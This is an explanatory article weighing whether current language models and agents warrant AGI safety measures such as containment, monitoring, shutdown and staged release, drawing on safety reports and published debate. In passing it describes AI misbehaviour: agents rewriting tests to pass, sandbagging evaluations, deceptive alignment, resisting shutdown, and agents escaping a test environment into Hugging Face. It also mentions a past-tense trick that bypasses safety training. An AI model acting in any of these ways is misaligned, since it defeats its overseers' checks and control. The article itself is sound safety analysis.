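# Whether general-purpose language models warrant safety measures designed for AGI

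## What the question asks and what AGI safety measures are

AGI safety measures are precautions that researchers first proposed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. They include keeping a system inside a restricted computing environment, testing it for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, and making sure people can switch it off. When researchers first proposed these measures, there was no system to apply them to. General-purpose language models now exist. Developers train them mainly on text, and the models can do a wide range of tasks, sometimes after adaptation. Whether they warrant the same precautions depends on both the models and the people who take their advice.

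The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the release that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Specialists interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) doubted it, and OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

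The precautions a system needs depend on the danger it poses, which depends on what it can do and what it can access. Deciding whether a system is AGI would therefore not determine which precautions it needs. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests because the model could break into computers, which is a separate matter from whether it is AGI.

### From language model to chatbot to agent

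A language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure of nodes connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. During training, an algorithm, not a person, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's output and examples.

In pre-training, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a passage. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. This is why training on one narrow task can produce a model with many uses. Pre-training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, says it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

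Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers refine it in post-training. They may train it further on examples of good responses, or reward outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they can reward correct answers directly. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer. These steps improve performance on hard problems, and people can read them to try to understand what a model is doing.

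A chatbot is a model of this kind plus ordinary software, including a chat window, a filter for harmful text and, usually, a connection to the web. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Code that developers call scaffolding connects the model to things like a browser, a file system and a memory. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends, with little or no human oversight. In OpenAI's demonstration, as Fried describes it, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

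A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's output, whereas a computer carries out an agent's output directly. Both systems can use the same weights, so testing the model alone gives limited evidence about the risk of the finished system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators document the system version, environment and task along with the score.

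### General-purpose AI, AGI and misalignment

Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025), in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, warn readers not to treat "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. They define a model as general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task, or if someone can adapt it to do them, for example through further training, careful prompting or building it into a larger system. The model still counts as general-purpose after someone has fitted it to a narrow job. The category includes language models, image generators and AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. The definition sets no level of skill, so a mediocre model that can translate, summarise and write a little code qualifies.

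AGI implies a level of ability as well as generality. Bengio and colleagues note that the term has no universal definition but typically refers to a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The February 2026 edition of the review, which came out seven months before Brockman's announcement, still describes such a system as hypothetical.

Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People who care mostly about breadth can therefore say AGI arrived early. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that it arrived "when we started to have language", meaning with models that most users would now find weak.

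Definitions differ on other points too. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used "generally smarter than humans", which Constantin (2026) quotes alongside Brockman's remark in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Casper and colleagues define AGI as able to do most cognitive work as well as humans, which they take to imply a high degree of autonomy. A system that only answered questions, however well, might meet the international review's definition but not the charter's, because it would not be autonomous.

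Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that the charter's wording contains a value judgement about which work counts as economically valuable. She responded to the other wording by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Her objections concern measurement, but they are also a good reason not to base a safety rule on the term "AGI". A regulator who required containment "for AGI" would first have to settle what the term means, which the field still disputes.

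The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The humans may be the developers, the users or society as a whole, so a model can be aligned with one group and misaligned with another. Misalignment is easy to confuse with plain error, such as a chatbot inventing a court case. If developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the agent learns to rewrite the tests, it is misaligned because it is competently pursuing an aim that nobody intended.

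The coding agent illustrates goal misspecification, in which the objective is an imperfect stand-in for what developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that fits its training data and then applies it wrongly to new data. Error and misalignment both make a system unreliable, and an observer often cannot tell from a single bad output which one caused it. They need different remedies because errors tend to scatter, whereas an unintended aim repeatedly shifts the system's behaviour in one direction, which may include working against a safeguard.

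### The measures and the dangers behind them

Most AGI precautions are meant to guard against a system that has an unintended aim and enough ability to resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Developers could not count on having a chance to learn from such a failure and try again. The following are the main measures researchers have proposed.

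| Measure | What it does | Danger behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment ("boxing") | Limits what the system can reach or affect, for example by cutting off the internet or restricting which files it can open | The system acts on the outside world in pursuit of an unintended aim, or copies itself elsewhere |
| Restriction to answering questions ("oracle AI") | Leaves the system no way to affect the world except through its answers | A capable system carries out plans of its own |
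| Dangerous-capability testing before release | Measures whether the system can, for example, break into protected computers or help someone make a biological weapon | Developers learn of a catastrophic ability only after the system or a user has exercised it |
| Monitoring | Records and checks the system's actions, and where possible its reasoning, while it runs | The system behaves well under test and differently afterwards |
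| Reliable shutdown | Lets people halt the system at any point and stops the system from interfering | The system resists, since it cannot reach its goal once it is off |
| Protection of model weights | Secures the trained model's files against theft and copying | Thieves, or the system itself, run a copy beyond the developer's safeguards |
| Staged or withheld release | Gives access to a few vetted users first, or to nobody outside the developer | Harm spreads before anyone can respond, and the developer cannot recall the model |

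Several of these measures are older than the debate about AGI. Security engineers have long run untrusted programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, and guarded valuable files against theft. In ordinary computer security the adversary is a person, but AGI researchers added the possibility that it is the software itself, and that the software is more capable than the people who built the sandbox.

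Current guidance for agents includes measures similar to the original proposals. Casper and colleagues set out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight. None of these principles requires establishing that the agent is AGI. An agent with access to a company's payroll can do damage through incompetence alone, and limiting its permissions helps whatever the cause.

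Speaking to reporters about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mentioned two kinds of monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, overseers examine the reasoning that a model writes out. In activation monitoring, they examine the numbers inside the network as it runs. Reading the chain of thought is much easier, but it works only while the written steps are legible and bear some relation to what the model goes on to do.

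The measures also depend on one another, and protecting the weights matters more than its place in the table might suggest. Monitoring, shutdown and containment all require the developer to control the computers on which the model runs. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall these open-weight models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. For these models, the developer has to rely heavily on what it does before release. Testing also has to be harsher because a user may retrain the model for harm, and Casper and colleagues list tests of such retraining among their priorities.

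### How ordinary product safety differs

Companies that sell chatbots already take precautions that have nothing to do with AGI. They use content filters to block harmful requests or replies, test how often a model gets questions with known answers wrong, and display a notice under the chat window advising people to check important facts. Manufacturers of household appliances similarly reduce common faults, warn customers about the rest, and fix problems that customers report.

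This works tolerably well when each failure is small enough to learn from, but less well for rare actions that nobody can undo. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day, and each step has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying something irreplaceable, it will cause a disaster about every ten days on average, despite being 99.99% accurate. Higher accuracy would only make these disasters less frequent. Containment would limit what a bad step could affect, and monitoring with a working off switch might stop it.

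Ordinary product testers also assume that a product behaves the same in tests as in use. AGI safety researchers do not make this assumption. They use the term "sandbagging" for a system performing below its real ability in an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. If a model can do that, a reassuring result may show little beyond how the model behaves under test conditions, so evaluators need methods that work even when it recognises the test.

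Casper and colleagues put the two kinds of concern under separate headings. For mental health and consumer protection, they want developers to measure sycophancy (a model's tendency to affirm users' beliefs, even harmful ones), study effects on mental health through gradual rollouts resembling clinical trials, and watch for vulnerable users. For loss of control, they call for tests that remain valid when a model knows it is being tested, chains of thought that stay honest and readable, and checks on the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI. Both lists include monitoring, but the first uses it to find people in trouble and the second to find models evading oversight. Whether a technique is an AGI measure therefore depends on which danger it is meant to address.

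AGI measures also differ from product safety in more than strictness. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, a sandbox doesn't help, because it blocks everything except the chatbot's answers.

These measures can also have serious drawbacks. A withheld model helps nobody outside the company, and an agent without internet access cannot book the tennis court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A precaution is warranted when the system plausibly poses the danger and the measure would reduce it enough to justify what people give up. The answer can differ between rows of the table, and between a chatbot and an agent that run on the same model.

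### The models' conduct and their users' reliance

Part of the question is what the models might do. The answer depends on how broad and strong their abilities are, how consistently they behave as intended, and what has happened when they had access to real systems. Benchmarks, controlled tests and incident records all provide relevant evidence, and most of the table addresses this part.

The other part concerns what people do with a model's advice, and it would remain even if every model were securely contained. Reliance is the extent to which a person's decisions follow that advice. It can shift decision power, the ability to determine what is done, without changing anyone's formal rights. If a hospital doctor approves every recommendation from a model without reading it, the doctor still has the authority to decide, but the model's output determines the treatment. If a faulty recommendation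 harms a patient, the doctor may not have known of the fault and the developer never saw the patient, so nobody may have had the control or knowledge needed to be fairly blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive loss of control" for the same process at the scale of a society, in which people come to depend so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions that human control weakens. This can happen without any system escaping or disobeying. Restricting a model to answering questions does not protect against it, because people become dependent through the answers. Containment, shutdown and secure weights do not protect against it either. Testing, monitoring and gradual release might, if developers study the users as closely as they study the model.

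## Arguments from generality, learning and unreliability

Some researchers want AGI safety measures applied to today's language models because these models can already do a very wide range of tasks, they can change after release, and nobody can make them behave as intended every time. Each of these properties supports a separate argument, and none of the arguments depends on the model being AGI. The arguments support different measures, and each faces a serious objection.

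### Generality

The argument from generality concerns how much testing can cover:

1. A test shows how a system behaves in the situations that testers tried, and in others enough like them.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which people will use a general-purpose model, or assume that it behaves alike in all of them.
3. Testing use by use therefore leaves gaps.
4. Some of the gaps may hide serious harm.
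5. So developers need precautions that work without a list of uses, such as limits on what the system can reach and monitoring while it runs.

Testing each use separately works well for narrow AI. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) describe how evaluators check a system with a single task, such as screening tenants. They run the system on held-back data with known outcomes and count the errors. They know what to measure and what kind of input to expect, and another team can repeat the test. A language model trained to predict words isn't built for one such task, so evaluators test broad abilities instead, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those abilities and performance on a specific real task "often quite tenuous".

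A few tests can't establish that a language-model agent is safe, because nobody can assume that it will behave similarly in other situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts such agents with cars, which a few tests can show are safe to drive because they will behave similarly in many other situations. A few extreme lapses by an agent can also outweigh a great deal of good conduct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The report also describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies.

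*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, goes further, arguing that because possible harms are open-ended, nobody can assume that an overall test will reveal them, and an organisation considering a model has no evidence from before deployment. The last claim is too strong, because a police force that wants summaries of witness statements can try the model on old statements and compare the results with summaries by its own staff. But it can't extend the result to everything else that officers might type in.

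The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also start from the variety of uses, but they draw a different conclusion about where safeguards belong. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of such an email is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked sites work better, and they also work against human fraudsters. Wang and colleagues reach a similar view about law. Children's stories, legal drafting and lending decisions raise different dangers, and these uses share little except the technical properties of the model, such as its size. Rules based on those properties apply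 to every use but do little about any particular harm.

If this is right, generality is a reason to regulate uses rather than the model itself. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

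The objection also weakens the case for AGI safety measures less than it might seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want safeguards to be in a model's surroundings, and containment puts them there. For example, an engineer can deny an agent access to the payroll without changing the model. They would also keep red teaming, a form of testing before release in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm. Red teaming cannot show that a model is impossible to misuse, because someone always can misuse it, but they would use it for early warning of what attackers are becoming able to do. They would have outsiders lead it, since a developer has little incentive to discover a danger that it cannot fix.

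The argument is weaker where it moves from gaps in testing to serious harm. Computers and pens also have uses nobody can list, but that alone is not a reason to contain them. The harm an untested use could cause depends on the model's abilities and on what it can reach. Generality alone therefore supports broad testing and continued monitoring, but it supports containment only if the system can also reach something valuable.

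### Learning after release

Learning after release means any change in a deployed system's behaviour through its context, its stored memory or its weights. The argument from learning is about how long a test result stays valid:

1. A test result applies to the system as it was when evaluators tested it.
2. A deployed system can change.
3. A change can add abilities or shift behaviour in ways that the test did not cover.
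4. So a pass before release can expire, and someone has to retest the system, monitor it, or set limits that hold whatever it learns.

New tools and permissions have the same effect on a test result as learning, although they are not learning in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why by distinguishing the set of behaviours and capabilities that matter where people use the system from the set that evaluators have adequately characterised. A company that connects a tested assistant to its bank account enlarges the first set but not the second. The model is no more capable, but the company has less control over it because the company has not tested its safeguards with those permissions.

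Retraining that looks harmless can also make a model less reliable in ways that standard tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models a little extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Because the retraining was deliberate, the experiment gives no direct evidence about a system whose behavior changes through its own memory or a long conversation.

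One reply is that people make most of these changes and know when they do. Companies routinely update ordinary software after release and test each new version. On this view, a language model needs the same testing and nothing from the literature on AGI.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives a more ambitious version of the argument. He lists seventeen things that people contribute when a model solves a problem, including the training data, the network design, the choice of problem and the prompt. The machine contributes one, the adjustment of its parameters. In his view, crediting the model with the result is like crediting a marathon to a runner who drove most of the course and walked the last few feet. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and concludes that models with so much of it cannot be autonomous,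 generally intelligent or able to escape control. He expects danger to come from the models' stupidity and people's credulity instead.

The argument from learning withstands this objection because none of its premises requires autonomy. A manager who connects an assistant to a bank account can invalidate an earlier test without the assistant doing anything. The objection does narrow the remedy, however. If every change follows a human decision, retesting at each decision may be enough. Continuous monitoring becomes more important when a system's stored memory alters its behaviour between those decisions. Wang and colleagues point out that the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will later retrain it. The duty to retest then falls on a customer who may know little about how the model was developed.

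Roitblat's conclusion about control does not follow from his list. A car can roll down a hill even though engineers designed every part of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that talk of autonomy lets the company avoid responsibility. She says very basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in. If she is right, Roitblat may be right that the models lack intent, but containment still mattered. Roitblat also held that current models could not solve "insight problems" with no known answer, which now looks wrong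 because models have since proved mathematical results that had long been open.

People can also misjudge which changes matter. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that classic worries about AGI concern systems that can plan in secret and steer the world as people do. It argues that language models are not such systems, that they are "basically safe" even at a thousand times their size, and that their good behaviour reveals little about how an AGI would behave. The post describes a scenario in which researchers correctly conclude that language models are safe and then find a small design change that removes one of the models' limitations. The researchers still think of the result as a language model with a tweak, and do not notice that the tweak has removed the property that their conclusion depended on.

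A critical review below the post disputes its confidence about language models. The reviewer asks what still counts as a language model once developers add several more kinds of training, and points out that a system that learns to predict agents' decisions might acquire some agency itself. The post's argument also relies on the same limit applying to what language models can do and how dangerous they can be, and the post predicted that they would not make outstanding scientific discoveries. As models make such discoveries in mathematics, the post's own reasoning gives a reason to reconsider its conclusion.

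### Unreliability

The remaining argument is closest to the traditional case for boxing an AGI:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a given model will behave as intended.
2. In some settings a single unintended action could do serious harm.
3. A limit outside the model, such as a permission that the model lacks, does not depend on the model behaving well.
4. So in those settings developers need outside limits.

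Few people dispute that AI models lack safety guarantees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems must often meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, partly because of goal misspecification and partly because researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of AGI alarm, agree that reliability is a problem. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote, which suggests that developers should measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged.

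But a model that is too unreliable to finish a long spreadsheet task would also have trouble carrying out a long harmful plan. Suppose a plan takes 100 steps, every step has to work, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 95% per step, it is about 0.6%.

The protection that unreliability provides is fragile. Real errors are not independent, and an agent that notices a mistake may be able to correct it or start again. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, three attempts give about a 75% chance of at least one success, provided that nobody notices the earlier failures and intervenes. Stopping the agent after its first failure depends on monitoring and a working off switch. The protection also shrinks as developers improve their products. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per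 step raises the chance of completing a 100-step plan from about 37% to about 90%.

A model can also cause serious harm without a plan, since a single action can destroy something irreplaceable. If a model takes a seriously harmful action in 0.01% of its runs, a million runs produce about 100 such actions, and developers can easily miss a rate this low. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of showing no harmful action, and developers would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures assume that the test runs resemble real use, which the argument from generality gives reason to doubt.

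The unreliability of today's models makes long, deliberate schemes somewhat less worrying, but it offers no reassurance about short accidents at scale. Limits on permissions address both risks. The case for measures meant only to stop an elaborate escape is weaker, at least until models become more dependable.

### The normal-technology position

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their view into a general account of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles earlier powerful technologies, such as electricity, in how slowly it spreads through an economy and how far existing institutions can control it. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent those capabilities from turning into power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They oppose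 the approach that assumes very capable systems will inevitably become powerful and therefore relies on giving them the right aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for keeping humans in control of AI come mostly from ordinary engineering. They recommend auditing before deployment and at intervals afterwards, real-time monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and least privilege, which gives a system only the access it needs. They also want designers to make an AI's actions reversible where possible. They consider it less useful to require a person to approve every action, because the person either starts approving without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor who skips the step. Much of this overlaps with the AGI precautions of testing, monitoring, shutdown and containment, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume a superintelligence.

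Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. Companies will not keep a badly controlled system, because it makes too many errors to be worth the money. This argument assumes that a system's conduct in minor tasks predicts its conduct in major ones, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* rejects. The argument would fail most seriously under deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI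 to help detect it. How far this optimism is justified depends on how well those methods work and whether developers use them.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the real risk may be zero and research may be able to find out. They think it is similar to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but the true chance was either zero or 100%, and further measurements could settle which. This kind of uncertainty is a reason to hesitate over drastic restrictions, but it also makes a good test more valuable, since a test is one way to resolve it.

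They firmly reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models or a ban on publishing weights. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that they leave many users dependent on a few models, so one flaw can affect them all. They instead propose building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and adapt. This includes better defences for hospitals and power grids, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not AI caused the attack.

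Critics have questioned both the essay's description of AI and its policy. *AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong post, accepts the points about benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that the essay understates how far AI may change human life. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell reads the essay as implying that anything we do now to prepare for superintelligence will prove mistargeted. That would be a strong objection to a measure whose only purpose is to prepare for superintelligence, but it has little force against limits on an agent's permissions, which prevent accidents today.

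In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It gives three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and so needs a stronger justification: it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. A measure may show only some of these signs. Voluntary evaluation before release ranks low on their scale, and they say it could give defenders time to prepare if done well. They call export controls on chips modest. Licensing regimes and restrictions on open-weight models rank much higher, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to grow steadily more intrusive because rivals can match the leading models within months.

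In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, Narayanan holds that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. Until then, the pair advise policymakers to pursue resilience and be ready to change course. That advice is sensible for measures that a government can tighten later, but much less so for published weights, which nobody can recall.

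### Strict controls and concentrated power

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that some precautions could create a danger of their own. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models and possibly licences to develop them. In his view, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. People inside the company can still study, retrain and use the full model without restriction, so they will become extremely powerful if AI does.

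Others would then try to obtain the same power. Model weights are numbers, so a thief can copy them. Howard also estimated in 2023 that an organisation could train its own model for around $100 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. Stopping them all would require surveillance of ordinary people's computers. Howard argues that the controls are unnecessary and do moderate harm if progress stalls, but help determine who holds AI if it becomes the most powerful technology in history. His objection is therefore strongest in the future for which researchers designed AGI safety measures.

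The Hugging Face break-in provides some support. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company had to defend itself with Chinese models. It could not use leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic because the Trump administration had required limits on their cybersecurity abilities before release. OpenAI reports that the attacking agents were running without its usual cyber safeguards. The restriction therefore hampered only the defender. This is a single case, and it does not show how many attacks the same restriction prevented.

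Other parts of Howard's argument are weaker. He maintains that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models, one of which it never intended to release. Testing is a kind of use, so his statement is technically true, but a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to the incident. He also warns that bad regulation may be impossible to undo, but the same may be true of releasing a model's weights. He urged regulators not to rush, citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Three years later, the president of OpenAI said he believed the company had reached AGI. Specialists dispute this, but such a low estimate is now a poor reason to wait.

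Howard's objection applies to licensing, withheld release and, to some extent, guarding weights, but not to a sandbox, an activity log or an off switch, because these do not stop anyone else from having the model. He supports regulating high-risk applications and wants safety checks before someone connects AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure.

### When a measure is worth its cost

The same expected-loss calculation can justify one measure and rule out another. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a loss *L*, and let *r* be the fraction by which a precaution costing *C* cuts that chance. The precaution reduces the expected loss from *pL* to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, so it is worth taking when *C* is less than *rpL*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*).

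The following figures are illustrative. They assume that each measure would cut the chance of the loss by 30%, so that *r* is 0.3.

| Measure | Cost | Possible loss | Worth it if the chance of the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | $2 million | $1 billion | 0.67% |
| Delayed release | $200 million | $1 billion | 67% |
| Test before release | $2 million | $100 billion | 0.0067% |
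| Delayed release | $200 million | $100 billion | 0.67% |

If disaster would cause a billion-dollar loss, the test is justified even when disaster is fairly unlikely, but the delay is justified only when disaster is more likely than not. If the loss would be a hundred times larger, the delay is justified at the same odds that justified the test before. Much of the disagreement about delaying models could therefore come from different beliefs about how bad the worst outcome would be, even among people who agree about how likely it is.

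The method's main weakness is that nobody knows *p*. *AI as Normal Technology* explains that a sound probability estimate requires either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model of the process, as poker players have. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not base decisions on such calculations.

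The threshold can still help without a precise estimate. Suppose that informed people put the chance anywhere between 0.1% and 5%. For a billion-dollar loss, the delay is not justified anywhere in that range, and the test is justified in only part of it. For a $100 billion loss, the test is justified across the whole range, while the case for the delay depends on whose estimate one accepts. Two of the four decisions are therefore settled even though the estimates differ fifty-fold. If the range ran from zero to 50%, as it might for a speculative risk, the calculation would settle much less.

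The other quantities are uncertain too. A test that a model can recognise and game might have an *r* close to zero, and a reassuring result could even encourage a careless release. Two precautions that catch the same faults achieve less together than their separate figures suggest. The cost of a delay includes lost benefits that nobody has measured, and the cost of licensing should include the concentration of power that worries Howard, which has no agreed monetary value.

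Irreversible losses are a deeper problem for the expected-value formula. The formula suits an insurer, who can offset losses in a bad year with premiums from other years. A society cannot offset a permanent catastrophe in this way, so it may reasonably be more cautious than the formula recommends, but there is no way to calculate from the formula how much more caution is warranted. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, the formula justifies any precaution with any chance of helping, including precautions that contradict each other. Some restrictions may also be permanent, so irreversibility is not always a reason for caution.

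The calculation depends on facts about a system and its surroundings. According to the critical review of the LessWrong post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, catastrophe becomes a real concern when a system's goal is too complex to specify correctly, it has to act in situations that nobody can rehearse and where a mistake could be catastrophic, and it is capable enough to make such a mistake. The reviewer thought that no AI system at the time met all these conditions. An agent that administers a hospital's network comes much closer to meeting them than a chatbot that helps with homework, which is still far from doing so. Calling either one AGI would not change its permissions, the size of the possible loss or the price of a sandbox, so the case for each precaution has to rest on those facts.

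## Benchmark evidence on how general current models are and how they learn

Much of the evidence about what current models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. They let people compare models with one another and sometimes with humans. By late 2026 the best models had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on several benchmarks designed to be hard, yet they still failed at much ordinary professional work. When choosing safety measures, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses matters more than any overall score.

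### The September 2026 claims

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman said people may eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with GPT-6 Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said simply that "AGI has arrived". Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and both help run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

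The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence proposed since 1950. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Nilsson's employment test requires a system to do the jobs that people do for pay. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society found that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, which was already the case before the current models.

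For the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra formalised and verified the proof. The result is therefore evidence about OpenAI's unreleased models. Benchmarks of its public products will tend to understate what those models can do.

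Two researchers who worked on AGI long before the current boom told Musser that today's models fall short of it, for different reasons. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel's standard is demanding, since a system that did everything an expert can do, but faster, would satisfy most definitions of AGI that refer to human ability.

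### Two ways to score generality

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed rating a system's performance separately from its breadth. The lowest level for an AI, "emerging", means roughly as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each rating can be narrow, as for a chess program, or general. A general rating requires reaching that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

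Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its 2023 competitors as emerging AGI, although the chatbots were competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays. They did not supply a set of tests, so nobody can simply calculate a level for Astra. Their framework rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts alone, because the same abilities carry different risks in different roles.

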